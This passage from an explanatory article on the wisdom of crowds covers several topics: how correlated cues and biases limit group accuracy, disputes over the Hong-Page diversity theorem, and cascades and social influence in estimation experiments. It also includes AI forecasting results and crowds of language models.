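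In a very large group, a fraction p × r_L of the members have correct information of their own. If this fraction is more than half, that is, if p is above 1/(2r_L), the majority is right even when the shared cue is wrong. If it is less than half, the majority is right only when the shared cue is right, so the group's accuracy is r_H.

One of their examples sets r_L at 0.55 and p at 0.75. In a huge group, about 41% of the members then have correct information of their own, 34% have incorrect information of their own and 25% follow the shared cue. When that cue is right, 66% of the group votes correctly, and when it is wrong, only 41% does. A quarter of the members therefore decide every vote. If the shared cue is no better than a coin toss (r_H = 0.5), neither is the group. The model gives these accuracies for groups of different sizes:

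| Members | Right when the shared cue is right | Right when the shared cue is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 41% | 54% |
| 5 | 78% | 34% | 56% |
| 15 | 91% | 24% | 57% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 4% | 52% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The best size here is 15. In a group that small, the votes often differ by chance from the expected mix. When the shared cue is wrong, each member has a 41% chance of being right, so a huge group would certainly fail, but a group of 15 still reaches the right answer about 24% of the time. When the cue is right, each member's chance rises to 66%, and the group of 15 fails just 9% of the time, because 66% is further above one half than 41% is below it.

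*Too many chefs* (2014), Princeton University's summary of the research, gives five to 20 members as the most accurate group size. But the best size depends on the parameters, as does how much accuracy a group loses by exceeding it. If the shared cue in the example were right 70% of the time, the best group would have 37 members and be right about 73% of the time, compared with 70% for an unlimited group. Kao and Couzin likewise find that small groups outperform huge ones by the most when the shared cue is poor.

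Kao and Couzin conclude that large groups are the most accurate in only a minority of environments. Animals that always followed the more reliable cue would keep getting more accurate as their group grew for half of the possible combinations of r_L and r_H. Animals that used each cue in proportion to its reliability would do so for 18% of them. These are shares of the combinations the model allows, and nobody knows how common each one is in nature. The result also depends on the kind of correlation. In a second model, a single cue's reliability rises and falls for all members at once, as a smell's might in turbulent water. The best group size in that model is usually either one or unlimited.

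A large group can get this benefit without removing anyone. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* describes how dividing a large group into subgroups can make it decide like a smaller one, which sometimes improves accuracy because it reduces the influence of the shared cue.

### Estimates that lean the same way

When people estimate a quantity, their competence has no 50% threshold to cross, but the theorem still applies through the median. Each guess of a weight is in effect also a vote on whether the weight exceeds any given figure, and the majority's answer depends on whether the median is above or below that figure. According to Galton's worksheets, the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb. With the same knowledge, a majority going by their guesses would have been right if asked whether the ox weighed more than 1,100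 lb, but wrong if asked whether it weighed more than 1,200 lb.

A small shared bias therefore matters most when the question is whether a quantity is above or below a value close to the true one, and betting on American football consists almost entirely of such questions. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin the favourite must beat for a bet on it to pay, and they aim to give a bet on either team an even chance of paying. When the New England Patriots were favourites over the Pittsburgh Steelers by 6.5 points, a bet on the Patriots paid only if they won by at least seven.

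Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, ran an experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 on National Football League games over a whole season. The point spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, so betting on the underdog was the better policy. The crowd still bet on favourites more often than on underdogs, even when the bettors knew about the disadvantage, and this bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced intuitive choices.

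When the crowd instead estimated the margin of victory, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate. Simmons explains why in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. People form a first impression by answering an easier question, which team will win, and ignoring the spread. The favourite is usually more likely to win, so they lean towards it and rarely change their minds. Someone asked to estimate the margin can't just name the better team. The fans evidently knew enough to predict the games well, but they didn't use that knowledge when betting against the spread.

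Expertise in related subjects does not stop people from preferring favourites. Simmons entered a prediction contest at the Wharton School, the business school where he worked, and all of his colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs over 239 games. This probably did little harm to their results, because the contest used the bookmakers' own spreads, which favourites beat about half the time. When the spreads are tilted against favourites, the same habit leads to many more wrong predictions.

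*When is a crowd wise?* reanalysed the football experiment and disputed part of its conclusion. It agreed that the bettors were biased and that the crowd was not particularly accurate, but found that the crowd still did better than a random member in every condition. That is a modest standard, which averaging guarantees for squared error. The finding is useful to someone who must follow either the crowd or a random fan, but following either would still have meant backing too many favourites.

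### Forecasts of AI progress

Like football fans betting on their intuitions, more careful forecasters can also lean the same way. In 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

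By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Three of the AI questions were about scores on benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

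| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated all four AI scores. That is stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one low probability would be, since unlikely things sometimes happen to good forecasters. But the four errors aren't separate, because AI progress in general was faster than the participants expected, which would have pushed every score above the forecasts at once. The specialists gave a higher probability in each case, so they seem to have known something that the superforecasters didn't. Both groups' probabilities were still too low, and averaging them would have produced worse forecasts than the specialists' own.

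This bias would have been hard to correct in advance, because the participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Raising every forecast of technological progress to allow for excessive caution would have improved the AI forecasts and made the climate ones worse.

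Over all 38 questions together, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. There was weak evidence that it beat a rule that always predicted no change, but it did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Knowledge also made a difference, as educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. On AI, though, even the better-informed crowd's forecasts fell well short of what happened.

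### How little the members need to know

Not every member of a crowd needs to be competent. Dietrich points out that a very large group will almost always be right if its votes are independent and its members' average chance of answering correctly is above one half. Suppose that 10 people in a crowd of 101 know the answer and the other 91 toss coins. The coin-tossers' votes will roughly cancel out, so the 10 who know will usually decide the result, and the majority will be right about 85% of the time. In a crowd of 1,001 with 100 who know, the majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand votes.

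Suppose instead that the other 91 share a misconception, and each has only a 40% chance of being right. With the same 10 informed members, the majority is right only about 19% of the time, and a larger crowd with the same proportions does even worse. When one member in ten is informed, the rest must be right at least 44% of the time for the majority of a large crowd to be right. Members who know nothing therefore do little harm, but those who share a misconception can easily outvote the informed. Some aggregation rules, such as the surprisingly popular method, are designed to find the right answer even when most members are wrong, which a plain majority vote cannot do.

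For estimates, likewise, the guesses must centre near the truth, however wild some of them are. In both cases, members' knowledge has to bear on the question as they understand it, a requirement the football bettors failed to meet. A good record on similar questions is evidence that a crowd has such knowledge, but the next question may still be a misleading one. The superforecasters, for example, had a good record when they put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%.

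## Diversity: which differences between members help

Members of a crowd can differ in what they know, how they reason, where they come from and what they answer. People call all four diversity, but these differences make the crowd's average answer more accurate only if they make members' errors less correlated.

Members can differ in information, methods, background or answers, and each difference can exist without the others. If two pollsters of the same age and training question different random samples of 1,000 voters and both report 52%, only their information differs. If two economists with similar careers study the same figures and both predict growth of 2%, one by extending the past trend and the other by adding up forecasts for each industry, only their methods differ. A retired man in Lagos and a young woman in Oslo who put the same figures into the same formula differ only in background.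 Two classmates who glance at the same jar and estimate its contents in the same way may differ only in their answers, say 800 and 900, because guesses are partly random.

The pollsters gain a lot from pooling their results, even though they happen to agree this time. An unlucky sample for one doesn't make an unlucky sample for the other more likely, so their sampling errors are uncorrelated over many polls. The economists' errors will be less correlated than those of two trend-followers if their two methods tend to fail in different circumstances. That seems likely, but both methods could depend on the same faulty figures. Differences in background help only indirectly, when they bring different information or methods. The classmates' slips are uncorrelated, so averaging reduces them, but their answers differ only because of error.

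The best way to arrange a group may also depend on how its members differ. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated agents who solve problems and talk to their neighbours. Mixing agents of different ability worked best at every stage, but when agents differed in knowledge, placing similar ones together worked best in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network.

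### Two candidates for one place

In *When is a crowd wise?*, Clintin Davis-Stober and three colleagues worked out what kind of member a crowd benefits from. They call a crowd wise if the expected squared error of its estimate is no larger than that of a randomly drawn member. The crowd's estimate can be any weighted average of its members' judgements with weights fixed in advance, and the random draw may favour members with good records.

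A plain average can fail this test if the lottery nearly always picks a very accurate member. But a weighted average always passes if each member's weight equals their chance of being drawn. The diversity prediction theorem holds for weighted averages too, so this one can't do worse than the lottery.

They also found that a crowd outperforms its members by the widest margin when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. The best person to add is therefore the one who differs most from the existing members. They compare this to an investor buying a share that does well when the others do badly.

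Suppose a theatre's only sales forecaster has a typical error of 10 tickets, and the theatre plans to hire a second forecaster and average their forecasts. Neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. If their typical errors are σ₁ (here, 10) and σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the expected squared error of the average is (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4.

| Candidate | Typical error alone | Correlation with the current forecaster | Typical error of the average |
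|---|---|---|---|
| Able, thinks alike | 8 | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Weaker, unrelated errors | 14 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Weaker, tends to err the opposite way | 14 | −0.5 | 6.2 |

The able candidate adds the least. Her forecasts would be more accurate alone than averaged with the current forecaster's, so if the theatre wants her, it should replace the current forecaster with her. Averaging the current forecaster's estimates with those of the weaker candidate, who errs in the opposite direction, gives a much smaller error than any of them could manage alone.

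It's hard to build a large crowd whose members tend to err in opposite directions. If members are equally accurate, the average correlation between their errors can't fall below −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of members, because the variance of their mean would otherwise be negative. The limit is −1 for two people, −0.25 for five and −0.01 for 101. Opposite errors can greatly improve the average judgement of a pair or a small committee, but in a large crowd the average correlation can't be much below zero, its value when errors are independent. People who follow the same news will also err together more often than in opposite directions.

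### The Hong-Page theorem

Differences between members can also help groups that don't average their judgements. In *Making the Difference*, Page says that the benefit in problem solving comes from combining people's tools, rather than from spreading risk, as it does for an investor. He and Lu Hong had set out this idea, which Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability", in 2004. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* reported that a randomly chosen team does better than a team of the best individual performers.

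Diversity here means differences in method, and demographic background isn't part of the mathematics. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who bases a defence of democracy on the result, divides the methods into ways of representing a problem, categorising it, generating solutions and predicting outcomes (Landemore 2013).

The theorem concerns a search for the best of a finite number of solutions. With one repair that critics supplied, its premises are:

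1. Everyone rates the solutions in the same way, one solution is the best, and no two are equally good. (The ban on ties is the repair.)
2. Given any solution, a solver either improves it or leaves it alone, and gains nothing from a second try.
3. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
4. From any solution short of the best, at least one solver can make an improvement.
5. One solver has a higher average result than all the others.
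6. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution.
7. There are unlimited identical copies of each solver.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are a team size and a larger pool size at which a randomly drawn team beats an equally large team of the pool's best solvers.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver moves from each solution.

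| Solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | to B | stays | to B |
| B | 0.50 | stays | to C | stays |
| C | 0.75 | to D | stays | stays |
| D | 1.00 | stays | stays | stays |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75 over the four starting points, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. But solver 1 gets stuck at B, and adding more copies of it would not help. Solver 2 can move the team from B to C, and solver 1 can then get from there to D, so the two together always reach D.

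Solvers 2 and 3 together beat solver 1, the best solver, even though both are weaker and neither can find the last step. They reach at least C from every starting point and average 0.81. Romaniega is therefore mistaken in saying that no team without solver 1 could outperform it here.

### Thompson's attack and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. It was false because it allowed ties between solutions. If B and C are equally good, one solver might move from B to C and another from C back to B, so the group could keep moving without finding a better solution. Ruling out ties fixes this.

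Her more serious objection is that the theorem is trivial. She illustrates the proof with six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die. If we pick a random team by throwing the die 50 times, it will almost certainly include all six kinds (the chance is above 99.9%). By premise 4, such a team always finds the best solution. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the 50 best solvers, they will all be copies of the single best one, which sometimes gets stuck. It follows almost directly from the premises that a team with every kind of solver beats a team of one solver repeated 50 times. She writes that the corrected theorem "has no mathematical interest and little content".

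Page advised employers choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants to keep the theorem in mind and seek out people who differ from one another. Thompson replies that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring because employers can't copy applicants, whereas the theorem compares 50 solvers copied from a set of six with the best 50 of 10,000 copied from the same set.

Romaniega adds that, under the premise about copies, a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would do no better than one. If copies could divide up the work, or keep improving an answer given more time, the theorem might not hold. The premises also imply that a large enough random team always finds the best answer and agrees on it unanimously. No real committee does this, which is a good reason to doubt that the premises describe real committees.

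Hong and Page's other evidence, a computer simulation, doesn't depend on copies. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. The simulation arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random height from 1 to 100. A solver was a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5), so there were 1,320 possible solvers. This one looked 12 points ahead and moved there if that point was higher, then did the same with 4 and 5, and kept repeating the list until none of the three led to a higher point. Teams of nine worked in relay, each member continuing from where the last had stopped.

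A team of nine solvers chosen at random reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for a team of the nine best individuals, and the random team did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best individuals were too alike. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so when one got stuck, the others had few new numbers to try.

The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the simulation breaks premise 4. Thompson points out that every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest lies just ahead, within the range of the numbers. In her version the numbers went up to 20, so the highest point is within range only about 1% of the time.

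She attributed the random team's success to randomness itself, which often improves algorithms. Teams she built to have the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also observed that the measure could just as well be called hostility, and the simulation would then show that hostility trumps ability.

According to Grim and colleagues, Page replied in 2015 that the problem of ties is easy to fix, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine political theorists' uses of the result. Grim and colleagues answer the point about randomness themselves. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both solvers try the same numbers. When Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different numbers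 as possible, these did significantly better than random ones. The benefit therefore came from variety of method, and Thompson had tested a poor measure of it.

Grim and colleagues themselves object to the word "ability". A solver that does well on a ring of random heights has been lucky, and its success doesn't carry over to the next ring, whereas real experts do well on new questions of the same kind. To model this, they smoothed the rings by setting a random height only every few points and drawing straight lines between them. On smoother rings the same solvers tended to do well each time, and once the random heights were more than about four points apart on average, the team of the best individuals beat the random team, though by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 when the gap averaged six points). Random teams regained the advantage if solvers could choose from a larger range of numbers,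 roughly three times the average gap or more, and increasing the team size also helped them.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates two of Hong and Page's models and finds that they give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability, though it does not rule out that diversity sometimes does. Duijf writes in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* that researchers have seldom studied the trade-off between diversity and ability in models radically different from these.

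Hong and Page's work still shows that the best individuals don't necessarily make the best team. Many people assume they do because of cases like Mayo-Wilson's example of a relay team, where the coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. Hong and Page's mechanism needs problems in which people can build on each other's partial progress and recognise improvements. Under those rules a weak member can never do harm, whereas everyone's error affects an average. The simulation study *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research and reports that individual ability tends to matter more than diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems, while diversity matters more in estimation. This fits poorly with the slogan "diversity trumps ability", because the theorem behind it is about solving problems.

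### Averaging only the best

Even in estimation, averaging only the few members with the best records, usually about five, can be more accurate than averaging the whole crowd. This average is called a select crowd.

A hypothetical crowd of 50 shows when a select crowd is more accurate than the whole crowd. Five members have a typical error of 10, the other 45 have a typical error of 30, and the members share no bias.

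| Estimate used | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if every pair has a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five best | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the five best | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Average of five picked at random | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Average of all 50 | 4.0 | 15.7 |

If errors are independent, those of the 45 weaker members cancel out so well that the whole crowd is slightly more accurate than the five best members. If errors are correlated, they don't cancel as well, and using only the five best cuts the error by more than half. But this requires knowing who the five best are, because five people chosen on a record that doesn't predict accuracy do worse than the whole crowd whether or not errors are correlated.

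Following one person makes sense only if she is much more accurate than everyone else. Suppose her typical error were 3, the next four people's were 10 each, and all five errors were independent. The average of the five estimates would typically be off by about 4, so her estimate alone would be better.

Mannes and colleagues note that the best member is hard to identify when a task is very easy or very hard, because people then perform too similarly. Meeting the candidates may not help much, because people take confidence and talkativeness as signs of expertise. An expert can sometimes prove that an answer is right, but questions that allow this are probably rare in organisations.

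### Asking the same person twice

Averaging can also help when the guesses come from the same person. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which people estimated eight percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later answered all eight again without warning. The average of their two answers was more accurate than either, especially for those who had waited three weeks. A second guess made immediately is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

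Joshua Fiechter and Nate Kornell, who wrote the paper, tested whether expertise changes this. They showed 63 people between 50 and 100 stars on a screen for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person saw every number ten times in different patterns. In a second experiment, 62 other people first did 12 practice rounds in which they learned the right answers. The curves that Fiechter and Kornell fitted to the results imply these typical errors, as a percentage of the true number:

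| | One guess | Ten guesses by one person | One guess each from ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38% | 31% | 23% |
| After training | 16% | 15% | 7% |

After training, averaging a person's own guesses no longer gave a detectable benefit, because the guesses had become so consistent that each new one added almost nothing. Fiechter and Kornell advise experts to consult other experts instead of averaging their own guesses.

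They had also suspected that training would weaken the benefit of asking other people, since experts may all rely on the same information. After training, averaging did remove less error in absolute terms, because there was less to remove, but it removed a larger share. Averaging ten people removed about 62% of the squared error before training and 80% after it. The practice rounds had evidently corrected much of the shared bias, leaving mostly individual errors, which cancel when averaged. Professional training won't always have this effect, because it can also teach everyone the same mistaken theory. A dozen rounds of counting stars with immediate feedback is also very different from the experience an economist gains over a career.

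### Crowds of language models

Repeated runs of one language model resemble repeated guesses by one person. The answers vary because the model generates words partly at random, but they all come from the same training. Models from different companies differ more, although their training data overlap.

In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) gave eight estimation problems to three AI models from 2025. They chose problems whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised, and hid the company names in the business questions. For each problem they averaged 30 runs of each model, then averaged a further 30 runs, ten from each model. The table gives the error of each average as a percentage of the true figure.

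| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average income | 14.3 | 20.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 126.3 | 403.1 | 40.7 | 72.1 |
| Restaurant spending per person | 13.0 | 6.1 | 29.5 | 6.0 |
| Petrol used in a car's lifetime | 38.5 | 13.1 | 85.8 | 41.7 |
| Blood donated per day | 9.4 | 1.1 | 54.8 | 15.8 |
| Share price, digital services company | 15.0 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 11.0 |
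| Share price, online retailer | 15.9 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 15.0 |
| Subscribers to a streaming service | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Averaging a model's own runs helped less the more the runs shared an error. On blood donations, a single Gemini run was off by 17% on average, but the mean of 30 runs was off by only 1% because the guesses fell on both sides of the truth. On the online retailer's share price, a single Claude run was off by 22.6%, and so was the mean of 30, because every run guessed too low. The runs differed by only a few dollars, and their mean was $42 below the true price of $185.

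Pooling the three models gave the lowest error on three of the eight problems, but those wins are weaker evidence for pooling than they seem. On restaurant spending, GPT-5 tended to guess too high and Claude too low, so their errors offset each other, though the result was barely better than Gemini's alone. On the two share prices, all three models' averages were too low, and an average of three low figures can't beat the best of them. The pooled estimate won there because it came from a fresh set of runs, which happened to be higher. Chance differences between runs also made the pooled estimate worse than all three models on the streaming question.

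The case for pooling is that no model was best on all eight problems. On seven of them, the pooled estimate had a smaller error than the average error of the three models.

Adding machines to a crowd of people, or people to a crowd of machines, should make the crowd's errors less alike. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, measured this in six sets of yes-or-no decisions: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on faked videos and one on whether criminals would be arrested again. The machine was a language model in one of the forecasting sets, and an image classifier or statistical model in the other five sets. People agreed with each other more than with the machine in every set except rearrest, even after allowing for how often each was right. In the rearrest set, they agreed slightly more with the machine.

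In Berger and colleagues' procedure, one person and the machine decide separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person settles it. In every set, this was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 percentage points (on rearrest) to 10.4 (on one of the skin cancer sets). It also beat majority votes of 15 people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than the vote of three.

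But in all six sets the machine was more accurate on its own. Their formula for independent decisions shows that a mixed crowd beats the machine only if the machine isn't much more accurate than the people. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 75%, the procedure is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a human majority. If the machine is right 85% of the time, the procedure is right 84.7% of the time, so adding the two people makes the result slightly less accurate than the machine alone.

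## Independence: when seeing others' answers hurts and when it helps

People who never see each other's answers are causally independent, but they can still make the same mistake, as when government advisers all read the same misleading figures. Talking can reduce people's errors, for example when two surveyors compare their measurements and discover that one of them misread the scale.

Surowiecki's condition is causal independence, meaning that the people around you don't determine your opinion. The formula for a crowd's error, however, contains only bias, scatter and correlation. Contact between members can change all three. It can spread one person's mistake to everyone, or spread knowledge that only a few people have.

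### Information cascades

Seeing other people's choices can ruin a crowd's judgement even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody wants to conform. Two papers showed this in 1992: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, and before anyone gets a tip, each is equally likely to be the better one. People arrive one at a time and choose. Each has a tip from a friend, which is right two times in three. They can see which restaurant earlier arrivals chose, but not what tips those people had.

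Ann arrives first and follows her tip, because it is her only information. Ben can work out her tip from her choice. If his own tip agrees with it, he follows both. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out, and we can suppose he then follows his own.

Cara comes third. If Ann and Ben both chose A, she knows both had tips for A. Suppose her own tip is for B. Each tip for A doubles the odds on A, and her tip halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of A. She should ignore her tip and choose A. Dan, who comes next, realises that Cara would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was, so he copies too, as does everyone after him, in what is called an information cascade.

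Ann's and Ben's tips are both right 4/9 of the time and both wrong 1/9 of the time. In the remaining 4/9 they disagree and cancel out, so Cara is in Ann's position and the process starts again. Because both tips are right four times as often as both are wrong, one cascade in five settles on the worse restaurant. If people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, as Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed, the share of wrong cascades is two in seven.

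If 101 people had voted on their own tips without watching each other, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. When they choose in sequence, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and adding ten thousand more people wouldn't help. Copying still makes sense for each of them, because a person late in the queue is right 80% of the time if she copies and 67% of the time if she follows her own tip. But the group does worse because it never learns what tips the copiers had.

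A cascade is easy to break for the same reason. Even after 50 people have copied Ann and Ben, the evidence for A is only 4 to 1. A restaurant critic who is right nine times in ten and thinks B is better should still choose B, because that opinion is 9 to 1 evidence in B's favour.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model on students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a". A die roll decided which urn was used. The students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and guess which urn it came from, and everyone heard the guesses. Each correct guess earned money. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where the draws made one possible. Some cascades were wrong because early draws happened to point to the wrong urn, which led later students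 to guess against their own draws even when those pointed to the right one.

The model loses so much information because a choice between two restaurants reveals little. Suppose people instead announced how likely they thought A was to be better. Ann would say 67%, and Ben would say 80% if his tip agreed with hers. If Cara then said 67%, everyone would know that her tip was for B. No information would be lost, so the last person to speak could use every tip.

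### An experiment in Zurich

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, argued that a crowd does worse when its members see each other's estimates, even though an estimate of a quantity reveals more than a yes-or-no choice. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12 students. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times. Every answer within 40% of the truth earned money, and closer answers earned more.

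For two of the questions, the students in a session learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's mean after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's answers. The first answers, which the students gave before seeing anything, were poor:

| Question | True value | Mean of first answers | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
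| Length of the Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| Zurich's population growth in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Rapes in Switzerland in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 |
| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so for guesses of 10 and 1,000 it is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, which is why the two means lie on opposite sides of the truth in every row. The students were still causally independent at this point, yet their typical answers were too low on all six questions.

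Lorenz and colleagues report three effects of seeing others' answers. First, the estimates converged, but the crowd's error, measured with the geometric mean, did not fall significantly. Second, the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. They scored its position from 6, if half of the 12 answers lay on each side of it, to 0, if all lay on one side, and seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one point. Third, the students became more confident, even though the crowd was no more accurate.

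Lorenz and colleagues say in a footnote that the error in the crowd's estimate fell slightly, especially when the students saw only the mean, although the word "undermine" in the paper's title suggests that the estimate got worse. The mean was far too high, and it pulled up answers that were mostly too low.

Farrell (2011) pointed out in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that the students themselves became more accurate. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. In the earlier example, five people guess 80, 95, 105, 110 and 130 when the truth is 100, so their mean is 104. If each of them moves nine-tenths of the way towards the mean, their guesses become 101.6, 103.1, 104.1, 104.6 and 106.6. The mean is still 104, but the average squared individual error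 falls from 290 to about 19.

But all five guesses are now too high. Someone who consulted these people would see that they agreed closely and conclude that the true value was almost certainly above 101. This is the danger Lorenz's team had in mind. *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011) calls it "collective tunnel vision", and adds that the students learned how well they had done only after stating their confidence, so success can't have made them confident. Both sides are right about the data. Seeing others' answers helped the students and barely changed the crowd's estimate, but it made their agreement a much worse guide to how far to trust that estimate.

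The lack of a clear improvement in the crowd's estimate was unexpected. In the Delphi method, people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier evidence that this kind of feedback makes estimates more accurate. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2021), Jayles, Sire and Kurvers asked 216 people 42 questions and found that individual accuracy improved about equally whether people saw others' answers in full or only the average. Participants followed others more readily when the others' answers were higher than their own, which helps on questions where most people guess too low.

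In one experiment, seeing the group's answer made the crowd less accurate. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London. In some rounds, a star on the map showed the average of the group's first answers before people answered again. When people could win a prize for their own accuracy, they moved towards the star, and the group's average ended up further from the truth. When the prize depended on the group's accuracy, the star had no such effect. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, the average doesn't change, so the group's answer can get worse only if people move by different fractions, for example because those with better answers move by a larger one.

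### Who sees whom

People with better answers usually seem to change them less after seeing what others said. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of people in a photograph wearing hats. Each person in a network first answered alone, then revised their answer twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to.

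In the decentralised networks, each person was linked to four others. In each centralised network, the researchers picked one person at random and linked them to the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Nobody knew which kind of network they were in. A control group of 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

The researchers predicted the results with a simple model in which people average their own answer with what they see:

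new answer = α × old answer + (1 − α) × average answer of the people they see

α is the weight someone gives their own view. Suppose the truth is 100, and three people who can all see each other's answers guess 100, 130 and 160, with a mean of 130. If α is 0.5 for all of them, their answers become 122.5, 130 and 137.5, and the mean stays at 130. If the accurate person's α is 0.9 instead, she moves only to 104.5, and the mean falls to 124.

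In a centralised network, the central person's position affects the result far more than anyone's stubbornness does. With α at 0.5 for everyone, that person's first answer makes up half of the group's final mean, and the first answers of the other 39 people together make up the other half.

The table gives the average error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of the first answers.

| Condition | First answers | Final answers |
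|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central answer pulls the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central answer pulls the group away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The decentralised groups improved on average in 12 of 13 trials, even as the spread of their answers shrank by 43%. In the centralised networks, the central person's answer pulled the group in the right direction on 30 of 57 tasks, little better than chance, and the average effect was close to zero.

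Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to accurate people revising their answers less than others did. This tendency held even after accounting for accurate people's answers usually being closer to their neighbours' to begin with. The decentralised groups in which it was strongest also improved the most.

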